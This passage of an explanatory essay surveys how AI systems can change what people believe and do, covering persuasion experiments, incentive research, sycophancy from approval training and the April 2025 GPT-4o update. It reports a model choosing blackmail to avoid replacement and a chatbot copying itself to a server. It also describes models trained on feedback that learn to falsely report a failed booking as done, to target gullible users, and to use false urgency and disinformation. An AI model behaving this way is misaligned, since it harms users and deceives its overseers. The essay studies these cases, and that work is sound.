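Suppose the bookshop owner sets w at 4, which is enough to make a well-informed agent honest. But the agent estimates that the false urgency will do 4 units of harm, when it will actually do 30. It scores that message at 60 − 16 = 44, compared with 40 for the honest one, and sends it. The agent counted the harm and did the sum correctly, but its estimate was too low. The owner could raise w further, but correcting the estimate would be better. This is difficult because an agent that works through email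 hears mostly from people who reply, and the people who lost an evening may not write back.

### Changing people as a way to succeed

When a system's success depends on what people do, it can succeed by changing the people. Iyad Rahwan, who heads the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin, gave Prospect magazine the hypothetical example of a machine whose task is to sell more IVF. It might learn to encourage people to delay having children, so that more of them would need IVF later. Rahwan said that only a very villainous person would think of this, but the machine's developers might not know it was happening.

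Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to spot such incentives in advance. They draw a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the system's decision, its score and the relevant facts about the world, and arrows showing what affects what. Their example is a system that recommends posts and scores points for clicks. It has two paths to a click:

- posts → clicks
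- posts → opinions → clicks

The system can get clicks directly, by finding posts that suit the reader, or indirectly, by changing the reader's opinions and therefore what they click on. Everitt and colleagues say the system has an instrumental control incentive over opinions if it can influence its score through them. To check this, we compare the clicks a post gets with the clicks the same post would get if a different post had already shaped the reader's opinions. If the two counts differ, the system can gain or lose clicks through the reader's opinions. The arrows show only that such an incentive is possible, and its size depends on the numbers in the model.

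A designer might remove this incentive by scoring the recommender on the clicks it would get if readers' opinions hadn't changed. This wouldn't work for the bookshop, because even an honest invitation can raise attendance only by changing what the reader believes. The owner needs the agent to influence people, and the diagram doesn't distinguish fair influence from unfair, so she has to do that herself.

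An incentive can also exist without a system acting on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a recommender that does better the more accurately it predicts clicks. It can do so by improving its predictions or by changing its audience, for example by driving away readers who are hard to predict. The researchers call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, and revealed if the system would learn to act on it with enough capacity and training.

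In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program has to predict two random numbers that are zero on average, so the best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The program loses some accuracy now in exchange for more later. With ordinary training, programs did not use this trick. The researchers then trained several programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This could lead to high rates of failure, meaning that programs used the trick, although the measure of performance had not changed. The researchers compared the programs' results after many rounds, by which time the trick had improved accuracy.

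The researchers found a similar pattern in a simulated news service, where recommenders that went through this selection shifted users' interests earlier, faster and further. The researchers had built the simulated users to change in response to what they saw, so the experiment doesn't show how easily real readers change. Moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its own influence, worked as a remedy in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

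A company that supplies agents to a thousand shops might select them in a similar way, by keeping the versions with the best attendance each month. If readers who are afraid of missing out are easier to attract, the versions it keeps may be the ones that increase that fear. No agent has to plan this. Turner warns against thinking of a reward as a system's goal, because rewards shape what a system does without necessarily making it want the reward. But readers get the same messages whether or not the system wants the reward. Krueger and colleagues note that training on human feedback has the same weakness, since a system can get better ratings by changing the people who rate it.

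### The objection that machines have no drives

LeCun and Zador dispute the danger in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the 2019 Scientific American article that started their debate with Russell. They argue that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems did not evolve this way, so they lack that instinct and can serve whatever goals we give them. They write that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who similarly complains that people project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

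LeCun and Zador are probably right that machines don't automatically inherit animal instincts. But the coffee robot and the agent with three messages make harmful choices without needing any instincts, because of their objective, the options they have and what their score leaves out.

LeCun's better argument is that designers would include safeguards. He compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. Designers can add terms to an objective and change them when problems appear, much as lawmakers add and revise laws for people and companies. The weight w is a simple safeguard, and it works if the owner sets it high enough and the harm estimates are accurate. Richard Mallah, another participant in the debate, replied that there are too many exceptions to write down one by one, and that companies have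 strong commercial reasons to release systems before getting them right.

LeCun still holds this view. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, an AI company, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed the leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them. He may be right about who was at fault, but his account also fits this section's argument that a system can do what people asked and still break into somebody else's computers. LeCun and his critics disagree mainly about how reliably companies will build safeguards.

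A newer objection is that the older examples involve systems that have no information except their reward. Much of the text a language model learns from condemns lying and hurting people, and developers train it further to avoid harm. When the owner says "fill the seats", the model can infer that she does not want a crowd in the road. LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers (Park Ji-eun, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). In terms of the three messages, such a model starts with a w above zero. This is an improvement on the robot and the vase, and it makes absurdly literal behaviour less likely.

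It doesn't settle how large w is. Human writing also contains a lot of advertising, where lines like "only four seats left" are common. Bengio adds that a system may understand what we want without acting on it. He considers a system with a main goal and a safety rule written in everyday language. When the system can easily satisfy both, there is no problem. When it can't, its search for a solution tends to find interpretations that follow the letter of the rule but not its spirit, as a company's lawyers might. For example, a rule against false claims might still let the agent write "seats are going fast" after two bookings.

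Some test results suggest that models will do harm despite this training, but the tests are often artificial. *Introducing LawZero* cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Quanta Magazine examined the transcripts of another test, by Apollo Research, in which a chatbot copied itself to a new server. The researchers had told it to pursue renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered, and had shown it how to make the copy. This is evidence that a model may take a harmful step when it is told to put one goal above everything else and is shown how to take that step. It is much weaker evidence about what a model does when a shopkeeper asks for a full room. Mitchell rejects the idea that these systems want to survive, but still thinks that giving them access to a bank account could be catastrophic, "even if they're just role-playing".

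Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, go further and argue that the feared system is a contradiction, because a truly general intelligence would notice when carrying out an order literally had become absurd, and would question the order. Bostrom would disagree, since he holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Archer and Suhendra do think that present language models pose risks, because these models can't question their plans in this way. But even a system that could do so might not notice anything absurd, since the agent that sends the false urgency message is doing what many competent marketers do.

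Russell's comparison with the gorillas that humans are driving towards extinction is also a reply to the argument about drives. Bengio notes that more than 900 species have gone extinct in the last 500 years. Someone who clears a forest to plant crops doesn't need an instinct to dominate gorillas, only a use for the land, the power to take it, and no sufficient reason to leave it alone. This also answers an objection raised in *The Selfish Machine*, that the comparison tells us little about a machine that did not evolve because natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas.

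The comparison is also weaker because gorillas have no say in what humans aim for, whereas humans write the objectives of AI systems and can rewrite them, at least while they still have enough influence. This advantage belongs mainly to developers and operators. For example, the bookshop owner can change her agent's instructions after the accident, but the cyclist had no say in them.

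## How far can AI change what people believe and do?

The attendance figures for the bookshop's three messages are fictional, but researchers have measured how well real AI systems persuade, in experiments with tens of thousands of people. Most of these experiments follow the same plan. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly pick some of them to chat with a language model whose instructions are to change their minds, while a control group has a neutral conversation or none. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers calculate:

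effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

If the group the models tried to persuade ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 points. The control group is needed because people's answers drift a little even when nobody tries to influence them. The researchers told the models to persuade, so the results are evidence of what a system can bring about through people, but much weaker evidence of what it would aim for without that instruction.

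### Conspiracy theories, candidates and policies

Much of this research started with a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who had people discuss a conspiracy theory with OpenAI's GPT-4. The conversations reduced belief in theories from faked moon landings to vaccine plots, and the researchers still found an effect two months later. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that such conversations also work when people think the AI is human, so people aren't simply deferring to a machine.

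AI can talk people into false beliefs as well as out of them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that people are not inherently better at resisting an AI that misleads them than one that informs them. However, more of the large changes in belief came from arguing against conspiracy theories, and a later correction could reverse the effect of arguing for them. The simplest remedy was to instruct the models to provide only accurate information, which made them far worse at promoting conspiracies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

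AI models can change political opinions too, though they have less effect on opinions of famous candidates. In a study that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 to 3 points, and that about a third of that increase remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate. It reached double digits in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer voters had firm views about it.

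Vargiu and Nai compare these shifts with the effect of political advertising, which probably changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. But the shifts are measured on a scale of support, where someone can move from 30 to 33 out of 100 and still prefer the other candidate.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared 19 models in three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed 707 political issues with them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average effect was 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month after chatting with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change.

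### Against human persuaders

An effect of 9 points is hard to interpret without knowing how large an effect a person could have. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models beat human writers in some earlier studies and lost in others, and attributes much of the variation to context. One problem with these comparisons is that the human writers often had little incentive to be persuasive.

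In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to persuade others. They gave 888 participants a quiz with two possible answers to each question and a reward for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had to steer them towards either the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful.

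Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude pushed it and 85.1% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude pushed it and 35.4% when a human did. Some of them would have given the wrong answer anyway, so the ten-point gap between Claude and the humans is more informative than either percentage alone. Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz, as people had more chances to discover that its advice was unreliable, while the human persuaders' influence didn't fade in this way.

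The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and its academic partners recruited expert persuaders rather than ordinary people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the policy issues. The debaters had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000, on top of a bonus for each conversation. The study also included 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group shifted people's opinions, compared with a neutral chat.

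| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human did reliably better than the AI.

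The AI's advantage depended on how much it could write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that the models have no rhetorical technique that humans lack. The result may not carry over to speech, where nobody can deliver 294 words that quickly, but an agent that works through email or chat isn't limited to human typing speed.

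### What makes a model persuasive

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared several possible sources of persuasive power.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking its replies with a model trained to predict persuasion | 2.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

The gain from facts is measured against models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that used some other well-known techniques, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than those models. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The experiments on debaters showed a similar pattern for both humans and AI, but they don't explain it. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more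 likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

To train for persuasion, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The 2.3-point gain was for models with publicly available weights, and commercial models gained less. The method raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o that cost far more to build. An operator therefore doesn't need the biggest system to get a persuasive one. Training models to imitate successful conversations brought no significant gain.

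Personalisation mattered less than many people feared. The researchers gave models a participant's own explanation of their views, and trained models on details such as age, gender and party, but each method added less than one point. Knowing a stranger's age and politics seems to help little, though these results don't rule out larger gains for an assistant that has known someone for years.

The same changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Fact-checking software, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting replies with the reward model also lowered accuracy, by about 2 points in the open models. Hackenburg and colleagues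 estimate that a system with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinions by about 16 points and nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

In the terms of Ward and colleagues' test, the evidence suggests that the models' false claims were closer to a side effect than a means to persuasion. Once the researchers took into account the total number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive. The researchers also told one model to make things up, and it became no more convincing. This second result is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one on voters, drew the same conclusion in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The models may have made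 false claims because they had to produce many claims quickly and ran out of good ones.

In the voter experiments, Lin and colleagues told their models to stick to facts, but the models still made some inaccurate claims, and made more of them when supporting right-leaning candidates. Readers can't be relied on to catch such claims. In the debater experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

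A model can also put unfair pressure on people without saying anything false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition, they told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. They then had another model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt and the false urgency that the bookshop agent used.

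At least one of these tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told the model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they did not. So a goal of persuading someone can be enough to produce some manipulation, even with a rule against deception. But using these tactics more often was not consistently linked to more success. On policy questions, the model told to manipulate did not change significantly more minds than the model given only the goal. If manipulation adds so little, an operator could forbid it without losing much persuasive power, but forbidding it would also leave most of the model's influence in place.

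### From opinions to actions

People's actions matter more than their beliefs for a program without a body. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. A model chatted with participants for about seven minutes without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

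Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Its effect on donations was smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation an average of 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They also did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised money for the organisation, but that result depended heavily on a single petition about child poverty.

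The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers compared 15 combinations of models and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither comparison showed a significant correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points. The lack of a correlation is not conclusive, because the researchers tested only eight strategies, which differed little in how many signatures they produced.

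The models changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but they gained signatures mainly from people who did. Someone who wants people to act may therefore not need to change any beliefs, and can instead look for people who already agree but haven't acted. The bookshop's agent did this when it wrote to reading groups, and Schiavo didn't need persuading that an event run by AI agents would be interesting.

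In the last of the experiments with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. Both amounts are small, and the money was a windfall, so the result is weak evidence about whether a chatbot could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

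Purchases show most clearly that influencing what people choose can differ from influencing what they want. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular ebook readers choose a free book from a large catalogue, having randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, about the rate expected by chance. Among those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% did. Only 22% of the people who used that chatbot reported noticing any bias.

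Labelling the books as sponsored and warning people in advance lowered the figure only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. But the chatbot did not make people want a book more. When the researchers offered participants a dollar instead of their book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the chatbot and the search page. Among those who had chatted with a persuasive bot, the share who kept their book was about 5 percentage points lower after they learned which books were sponsored. Participants were going to pick a book anyway, so the chatbot only had to change which one they picked.

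Google DeepMind's results are more mixed. Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini with a set of one-sided information cards on two actions in each of three fields. Gemini changed beliefs in all three fields, but it beat the cards on only two of the six actions, getting people to sign a policy petition and to stake bonus money on an investment plan. It had no significant advantage in getting people to donate to a campaign group, ask to see a financial or health adviser, or give up part of their bonus to try a food supplement. The cards were themselves persuasive, so this is a harder test than a comparison with a neutral chat.

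None of these experiments recorded how anyone voted. The evidence that AI can change what people do is quite strong for small, immediate actions, such as signing something or choosing between free books, but much weaker for actions that require more of people.

### Outside the experiment

Most of the effects also fade. In September 2026 the researchers went back to the participants in the debater experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The researchers also offered participants in the charity experiment a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and found that neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much people gave. A small lasting change in opinion could still matter in a close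 election, and a short-lived effect is enough for an agent that needs someone to do one thing the same day.

The participants were also unusually attentive. They were paid to have a conversation that, in the debater experiments, typically took 14 minutes. If only one in a hundred strangers approached by an agent chatted for that long and the rest ignored it, a 13-point effect on those who chatted would average 0.13 points across everyone approached. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of getting people to engage at all may limit AI's influence on behaviour more than the choice of technique does.

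People in the experiments also mostly heard one side. A voter at home hears from friends, newspapers and the opposing campaign, which can use the same models. Vargiu and Nai point out that people can also ignore a source altogether. Warnings may help less than hoped. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the AI had an effect in the voter experiments even though participants knew it would try to persuade them. The effect of relationships is also untested. Every persuader in the debater experiments was a stranger, and a chatbot that persuades better than a stranger may not persuade better than a close relative.

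### Could words make someone do anything?

The economist Bryan Caplan has said he is confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is objecting to the common idea that a superintelligent machine could talk anyone into anything, and nothing in these experiments contradicts his objection. The models moved opinions by several points and got some people to sign petitions, but many participants were not persuaded. No ethical experiment could test Caplan's case directly. Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers cannot justify causing real harm to participants, which is why their fake investments and supplements put only a small bonus at risk.

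Intelligence also doesn't give an AI everything that makes people comply. A human persuader can often offer a job, friendship or a place in a group in return. A person who refuses a friend has to face them the next day, while someone who is tired of a chatbot can close the laptop.

But an AI with a goal would rarely have to rely on ten words. It could write to a person every day for months, learn what they respond to, and become somebody they ask for advice. The advantage of conversations over single messages gives some support to the idea that longer contact would be more persuasive, and so does one strategy in the petition study. The model led people from shared values to a stated intention and then to a pledge, which raised signing by 20.6 points. These effects came within a few minutes, however, and nobody yet knows whether months of contact would add to them. In the quiz, repeated contact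 made people trust Claude less. The effect of repeated contact on trust may depend on whether people can check the AI's advice and whether it tells them what they like to hear.

An AI could also approach many people, and would then need only a few to agree. If each person says yes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N people does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If one person in a thousand would agree to a request, an agent that writes to 5,000 people has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one who would. This is a weakness in Caplan's objection, which concerns one particular man and one request. But writing to many people doesn't help an agent that needs a specific person, such as the bank employee who has blocked its card. And if one recipient in a thousand would report the message, there is the same 99.3% chance that at least one will.

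Finally, people can cause harm without agreeing to do anything harmful. Participants in the experiments readily agreed to small requests, and such requests can be parts of something larger. The 200 people who blocked the road outside the bookshop had agreed only to come and meet a novelist. The agent didn't need to ask them to knock a cyclist off her bicycle, which most of them would have refused to do.

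## Can persuasion do harm that nobody designed?

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models to change people's minds. A model can also learn to influence people without being told to, if its training rewards replies that people like. One common result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

### Training on approval

When a developer trains a model with rewards, each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and appeals to users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers commonly use a reward model, like the one in the persuasion experiments but trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Most of its training data record what people prefer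 at the time, which may differ from what is good for them later.

Suppose the bookshop owner adds a chat assistant to her website, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A customer pastes in a chapter of his novel and asks whether he should quit his job to finish it. The assistant can give him a frank opinion or flatter him. Say that customers approve of 60% of frank replies and 80% of flattering ones, that the assistant starts by flattering one customer in ten, and that its supplier retrains it each month on the replies that earned a thumbs up. The ratio of flattering to frank replies is then

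ratio after n months = 1/9 × (0.8 / 0.6)^n

The share of flattering replies rises from 10% to 13% after one month, 53% after eight and 92% after sixteen. Most customers liked the frank replies too, and nobody asked the assistant to mislead anyone. The formula leaves out the other reward signals, and a strong enough reward for accuracy would stop the increase in flattery.

Ward and colleagues' test implies that the model flatters the customer to win his approval, and that his resignation is a side effect. If he were certain to press thumbs up anyway, flattering him would have no advantage. If he were certain to quit his job anyway, flattery would still earn more approval than frankness. The buttons don't record whether he resigned, so unless the model itself predicted that he would, the side effect is also unforeseen.

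### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies were already using people's reactions to decide what to show them. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking system predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested the system's effects on 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the system would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about these tweets in random order.

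The tweets the system picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Yet participants did not prefer the political tweets the system picked for them. Ranking tweets instead by what users said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility, but may have increased content that agreed with the reader's existing views.

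This is good evidence of causation because each person rated both sets of tweets, so the differences can't be due to angry people using Twitter more or following angrier accounts. But it covers only how people felt just after reading a tweet, and the effect on their view of opponents was fairly small.

If people reply to a tweet because it angers them, their anger is a means to engagement. Their lower opinion of the other party is more likely to be a side effect, because it doesn't serve the ranking system's objective unless it also leads to more engagement. The system predicted only engagement, so it did not predict this effect. Twitter's engineers may or may not have expected it.

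### Simulated users

A feed can only choose among posts that people have already written, but a chatbot can write a new reply for each user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when approval shapes those replies. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to be safe, over several rounds of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users.

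In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them. In another, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users usually gave bad ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to question whether they should travel. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had behaved well in almost every setting.

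In reality, not every therapy user would reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated this part of the experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Invented approval rates can illustrate why training favours this.

| How the model replies | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall approval |
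|---|---|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encouraging with everyone | 30% | 90% | 31.2% |
| Encouraging only with the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the model's ratings, but encouraging only the susceptible 2% earns 1.2 points more than being frank with everyone. To do this, the model has to tell the two groups apart. The researchers had written background details suggesting that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when the descriptions did not directly call them gullible. A paid rater is harder to exploit this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

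The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into the data. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Second, they had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about the booking to subtler attempts to talk the user out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original. A developer who relied on average scores could easily miss a problem that affects one user in fifty.

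Some harms in the experiment were side effects, and others were a means to a good rating. In the therapy setting, the user rated the reply straight away, so any later drug use was a side effect. The false belief that a trip was booked was a means, because the good rating depended on it. In a third setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly, so the harmful act itself was a means. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this last setup is unrealistic.

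These grades describe what the reward favoured, but the model's aims are harder to determine. When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. Some of the reasoning showed a willingness to manipulate people, supposedly for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues hesitate to call this intent, because written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

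The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful advice, but not how many real users would.

### Competition for customers, votes and attention

A company also has to compete with the messages its rivals' systems produce. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this pressure in three markets. A model wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news stories. An audience of 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between the two messages and explained their choices. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning message and, in one version of the method, to also predict the audience's explanations.

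According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The models produced this deceptive content even though they were instructed to remain truthful. The paper calls this trade of good behaviour for competitive success "Moloch's bargain".

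The percentages for harm are relative increases, and the largest one started from a very low rate. The first two pairs combine results from different runs. For example, the 4.9% gain in votes came from a Llama model, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from a Qwen model whose gain in votes was about half as large. The next table covers only the training that included the audience's comments. The gain is how far above 50% the trained model scored in head-to-head contests with its untrained version, and the last two columns show the share of messages that a checking model judged false or misleading.

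| Market and model | Gain in points | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm that El and Zou checked, though most of the increases were small. In one case, the model became more truthful while gaining attention. The types of harm also included populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. There is some evidence that the gains in persuasiveness carry over to real people, as human participants chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

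It is less clear that the false claims produced the gains. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better, so the falsehood there looks more like a side effect of training than a means to a sale. That would fit with the persuasion experiments, where false claims were no more convincing than true ones. The inflated death toll in one social media post was more likely a means of winning over the audience, because a larger disaster attracts more attention. Researchers could check by correcting the false claims and seeing whether the audience still preferred the messages. In either case, the simulated audience only picked a message, so if readers later believed a post and acted on it, that would be a side effect.

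### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw a similar problem in a product that hundreds of millions of people use. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

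The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

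Before OpenAI released the update, its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its expert testers had said that the new model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the company's release checks tested for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI went ahead on the basis of those results and later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval was weak evidence that the model was safe, because the update had trained the model partly to earn approval.

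The model's goal was users' approval, and agreeing with them was a means to it. Harm to a user who acted on a bad impulse was a side effect. OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a general risk, but it did not intend it and evidently did not expect this update to cause it.

The episode also gives better evidence about cause than most real events. ChatGPT's users did not change over a single weekend, so the sudden change in its replies must have come from the update. OpenAI is less sure which part of the update was responsible, but says the thumbs ratings likely played a role. We can't tell from the episode how many people were harmed. OpenAI could investigate this by comparing signs of distress in conversations from before, during and after those few days.

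### A chatbot and a plan to kill the Queen

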